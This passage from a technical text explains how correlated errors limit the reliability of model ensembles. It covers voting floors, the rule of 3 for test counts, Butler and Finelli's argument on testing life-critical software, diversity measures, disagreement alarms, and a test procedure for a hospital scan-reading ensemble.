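as the number of models grows without limit. Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. As in the theory of voting, a very large vote fails on the questions that more than half of the models get wrong. Here those are the questions with U below Φ⁻¹(ε)/√r, and the formula gives their share. The best rule can't avoid these errors, because it sees only how many models answered yes and how many answered no, and the majority is more likely to be right.

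| Error rate of each model | Floor at r = 0.2 | Floor at r = 0.55 | Floor at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 12.8% | 18.8% |

The floor appears here because a normal distribution has no lower limit, so some questions are always hard enough that most of the models get them wrong. Positive correlation alone does not create a floor, as the earlier example with a difficulty of 1/3 on 30% of inputs showed. Whether real questions include such hard ones has to be measured.

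Turkmen and colleagues tested the copula on 12 language models and 4,183 medical exam questions, each turned into two yes-or-no questions. They fitted it to the rate at which each pair of models failed together. The fitted copula also closely matched the number of questions on which exactly three, six or ten models failed at once, which they had not fitted directly. The average r was 0.55, with values of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Using a model from another company therefore reduced the dependence but left much of it.

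They also proposed choosing members by starting with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adding the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. If errors were independent, this method would select the most accurate models. On the medical questions it selected two models from OpenAI and then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. An alternative rule that penalised models for giving similar answers picked much weaker ones, including one that was right only 66% of the time, and the error rate of its ensemble levelled off at about 17.3%.

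The gains over a single model were small. On the medical questions, the best single model was wrong about 16.9% of the time, the five models chosen by the new method 16.3%, and ensembles of the most accurate models 17.0% at best. On a broader set of exam questions, the best single model was wrong about 15.0% of the time and six chosen models 14.1%. Using all 13 available models raised the error rate to 17.1%. The floor can't explain that increase, because adding models never raises the error rate of the best possible rule for combining them. Turkmen and colleagues had to estimate their rule from data, and 13 models can produce 8,192 different patterns of yes and no, most of them too rare to show which answer is usually right.

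## Testing whether an ensemble is reliable enough

Turkmen and colleagues' ensemble slightly improved average accuracy on medical questions. But an ensemble can be more accurate than all of its members and still fail far too often, so a hospital deciding whether to rely on it needs an upper limit on how often it will fail on the hospital's own cases, and a stated level of confidence in that limit.

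### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers look for the rate p_u at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. Drug safety specialists use the approximation, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls the rule of 3.

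A claim of at most one failure in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 failure-free tests, and a claim of one in a million requires about three million. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The system's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in a million times would pass three million tests without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that fails once in ten million would do so 74% of the time.

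A neural network that takes a hundredth of a second per image can process three million test images in just over eight hours, but people would need 25,000 hours to label them at 30 seconds each. If the labellers make one mistake in a thousand, a perfect network will appear to fail about 3,000 times, and someone will have to check every case. The tests must also be independent, so thousands of video frames from one car journey provide far less evidence than the same number of frames from separate journeys.

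### Multiplying the members' failure rates

Redundancy seems to avoid the need for millions of tests. Suppose a system has two members, each of which fails once in 1,000 cases, and the system fails only when both do. If the members fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives one joint failure in a million cases. Measuring each member's rate takes thousands of tests, while measuring the joint rate directly would take millions.

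With an error correlation ρ of 0.1, the joint-failure formula from the theory of voting gives

$$0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.0001$$

or about once in 10,000. A correlation that looks weak makes the pair a hundred times less reliable than the multiplication suggests. At 0.60, the correlation between Jordan's image networks from different seeds, the two would fail together about once in 1,700 cases.

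To keep joint failures below two in a million, ρ would have to be about 0.001 or less. The tests that measured the members are too few to show that it is. If the pair fails together once in 10,000 cases, 3,000 tests will show no joint failure about three times out of four. Confirming that ρ is low enough means showing directly that joint failures are rarer than two in a million. That takes about 1.5 million tests without a joint failure, so most of the saving is lost.

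### Butler and Finelli's argument and the replies

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft software system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed once would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

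Assuming independence makes such figures look attainable. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system runs three versions of a program once a second and takes a vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, they put the chance anywhere from zero to about 1%.

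The vote fails whenever two versions fail together, so the system's failure rate is at least as high as the joint failure rate of any pair. If the system is to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also fail together less often than that, and measuring such a low joint rate is as hard as testing the whole system. A better model of coincident errors wouldn't help, because checking its predictions at such low rates would require the same amount of testing.

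It is also unsafe to extrapolate from a feasible test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. Experiments can't confirm independence at these failure rates, although they can refute it, as Knight and Leveson's did.

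The argument applies to failure rates below one in ten million per hour. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can verify such rates if a system receives few inputs and each test is fast. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They thought this of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, but a network that reads medical scans is closer to one input a day. Many networks also fail on several percent of inputs, so a few thousand tests will reveal plenty of joint failures. For these networks, direct testing is practical and doesn't require assuming independence.

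In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the question about 20 years after reaching a similar conclusion. They reject the fixed numerical limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that some readers had attributed to them. The reliability that testers can show depends on the system and the evidence, and cheap computing now allows very large numbers of simulated tests. The main doubt may then be whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct, a problem that also applies to a network tested on artificial fog.

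Littlewood and Strigini also describe how some engineers respond to this difficulty by rejecting probabilities for design faults altogether, while others cite the impossibility of testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure as a reason to certify software by how carefully its developers worked. The reliability calculation used in certifying the Airbus A320 left out software failures, according to Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

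Littlewood and Strigini treat careful development as evidence that a program may contain no faults at all. If one of two channels might be fault-free, the probability that both fail on an input is at most the probability that this channel has faults multiplied by the other channel's failure rate. This bound doesn't require the channels to fail independently. A trained network can't plausibly be fault-free, but a short hand-written check on its output might be.

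### Four measures of overlap

Suppose two members, A and B, classify the same 10,000 test inputs:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 9,300 | 300 |
| A wrong | 200 | 200 |

A is wrong on 4% of inputs and B on 5%. Let a be the number of inputs that both get right, b the number that only B gets wrong, c the number that only A gets wrong, and d the number that both get wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compare ten measures of diversity, including these four:

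| Measure | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate, or double fault | d divided by all inputs | 2% |
| Error correlation ρ | (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] | 0.42 |
| Q statistic | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.94 |
| Kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.42 |

Kappa is calculated in the same way as error consistency. Here, the observed agreement is 95% and the chance agreement is 91.4%. Kappa stays close to ρ when the members have similar error rates.

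Q can be much higher than ρ and kappa for the same pair of members. It equals 1 whenever one member is never wrong alone, even if the other often is. For the earlier pair that each fail once in 1,000 cases and fail together about once in 10,000, ρ and kappa are both 0.1 but Q is 0.98, so the members look almost independent by ρ and almost identical by Q.

The joint failure rate is the most useful of the four for a reliability claim, because it is the failure rate of a system that fails only when both members do. It reflects the members' accuracy as well as their dependence, since more accurate members fail together less often. To judge dependence, testers can compare it with the product of the members' error rates, which is 0.2% here, a tenth of the observed rate.

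### Diversity scores are poor predictors

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether the ten measures could predict how well an ensemble would do. In simulated ensembles whose members were about equally accurate and whose pairs were all about equally dependent, every measure closely tracked the gain from voting, with rank correlations above 0.93 in absolute value.

The relationship between diversity and the accuracy of the vote weakened when some pairs of classifiers could be more dependent than others. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways three classifiers could each get 18 of 30 inputs right. Most of the diversity measures had a rank correlation of only 0.52 with the accuracy of the vote. In one case, the errors had a slightly negative average correlation, which would normally count as good diversity, but the vote got only 17 inputs right, one fewer than each classifier alone.

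The measures did even worse on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 ensembles of three simple classifiers to diagnose breast cancer, giving each member different measurements. Ignoring sign, the rank correlation between diversity and how much the vote improved on the best member never exceeded 0.38, and it was only 0.17 for Q. They concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value there. However, the gains were small and the test set had fewer than 300 patients, so chance may have hidden some of the relationship.

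The joint failure rate sometimes tracked the vote's accuracy much better. Among 500 ensembles of bagged neural networks that classified speech sounds, the rank correlation between the two was −0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva likewise found that only the joint failure rate and a measure based on input difficulty tracked accuracy reasonably well. They expected this because both measures are indirectly tied to the ensemble's accuracy. An ensemble with more accurate members has fewer joint failures even if their errors overlap just as much.

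Calculating any of these diversity measures requires the correct answers, so using them doesn't reduce the amount of labelling needed. Testers who have the correct answers and the members' outputs can apply the ensemble's own combining rule and count its mistakes. That count also covers cases where three or more members fail together, which pairwise measures miss. Diversity measures can still help explain why an ensemble fails, for example by identifying two members that nearly always make the same mistakes.

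### Disagreement as an alarm

When a system uses disagreement between members as an alarm, the share of errors it catches is the number of wrong answers that trigger the alarm divided by the number of wrong answers the system would give without it.

In the table above, suppose the system uses A's answers and raises an alarm whenever B's answer differs. A makes 400 errors. The alarm catches the 200 that A makes alone, because B is right on those inputs. When both are wrong, the alarm works only if their wrong answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when both models in a pair of language models were wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on one set of questions. At that rate, the alarm catches another 80 errors, for a total of 280 out of 400, or 70%. The system then gives a wrong answer without warning on 1.2% of inputs instead of 4%. It also raises 300 false alarms, when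 A is right and B is wrong. With only two classes, two wrong answers always match, so the alarm would catch just 50% of A's errors.

The share of errors the alarm catches depends heavily on how the checker differs from the network it checks. Based on the figures for Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' ImageNet models, a second ResNet-50 with a new seed would be right on 17% of the first one's errors. ALIGN, trained on different data with a different method, would be right on 47% of them. The alarm would catch these errors, plus any on which the two models chose different wrong classes.

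Conventional programs have done far better. Simcox reports that when researchers compared Knight and Leveson's programs in pairs, they detected more than 99% of the cases in which at least one program was wrong. Such cases averaged 1,384 per million inputs. With three programs, two or more were wrong on about 37 inputs per million, and in 35% of those cases at least two gave the same wrong answer.

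Adding a third program mainly improves availability. A pair disagreed, and so could give no trusted answer, on nearly 1,400 of every million inputs, while a trio lacked a majority on only about 24. But the trio can't give fewer wrong answers than a pair drawn from it, because two programs that agree on a wrong answer outvote the third.

An alarm is most useful when the system has a safe state to fall back on. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give the wings more lift at low speed. Separate teams wrote the programs for different microprocessors, and if their outputs disagree, brakes freeze the surfaces. This makes dangerous movements less likely but stoppages more likely. Traverse and colleagues explain that uncontrolled movement of the surfaces can be catastrophic, while losing the use of them only gives the crew more work.

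Simcox reports 750,000 flying hours up to May 1985 without an erroneous movement. By the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate was below four per million hours. The target was below one per billion, so the record fell short of demonstrating it by a factor of 4,000. The rest of the case depended on the two programs having been designed independently.

A hospital can have a doctor read a scan when two networks disagree about it. A car in fast traffic may have no equally safe response, and disconnecting its driving system could cause a crash. Such a system needs a way to detect a failure and members that can keep working after one.

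### A test procedure

Suppose a hospital wants an ensemble that gives a wrong diagnosis without raising an alarm on at most one scan in 1,000. Before testing, the testers should write down this requirement, what counts as a failure, and how many alarms the doctors can handle. To show with 95% confidence that the ensemble meets the requirement, they need at least 3,000 scans with no failures. If they test 10,000 scans, they can allow up to four failures, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.09%.

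The test scans should be new and come from the kinds of patients and machines the ensemble will be used with, in realistic proportions and normally with one scan per patient. Rare conditions need additional tests. If 1% of patients have a metal implant, 10,000 scans will include about 100 such patients, and even if the ensemble makes no errors on them, the test shows only that its failure rate for patients with implants is below about 3%.

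The builder must choose the members, the combining rule and the alarm threshold using data not used in the test. Otherwise a perfect score may only reflect the selection, as with Sharkey and Sharkey's diesel-engine ensemble. In Popov and Littlewood's analysis of a related problem in software, developers who test several versions of a program on the same inputs and fix every fault they find make each version more reliable, but may also make the versions more alike in the faults that remain. If a test leads the builder to change the ensemble, the builder needs new test data to support the final reliability claim.

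For each scan, the testers should record the system's output, how many members were wrong, and whether those members gave the same wrong answer. They count the system's failures to check the reliability claim, and the scans on which members failed together to see whether adding more members of the same kind could help.

Testers should also split the results by input difficulty. Five members can estimate difficulty only roughly, but a few dozen extra networks can estimate it better. Suppose the ensemble fails on 0.01% of easy scans and 2% of hard ones. If 4% of scans are hard, the overall failure rate is about 0.09%, which meets the target. At a hospital where 8% are hard, the same ensemble would fail on about 0.17%.

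Finally, the testers should run the same scans through a single model that was tuned as carefully as the ensemble and took as much computation to train and run. Only the scans on which exactly one system fails can show which is more reliable. If the ensemble fails alone on two scans and the single model fails alone on eight, the ensemble looks better, but if the two were equally reliable, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. A single model can also raise an alarm when its confidence is low. The testers should set both alarms to refer the same number of scans to a doctor and compare the share of errors each one catches.
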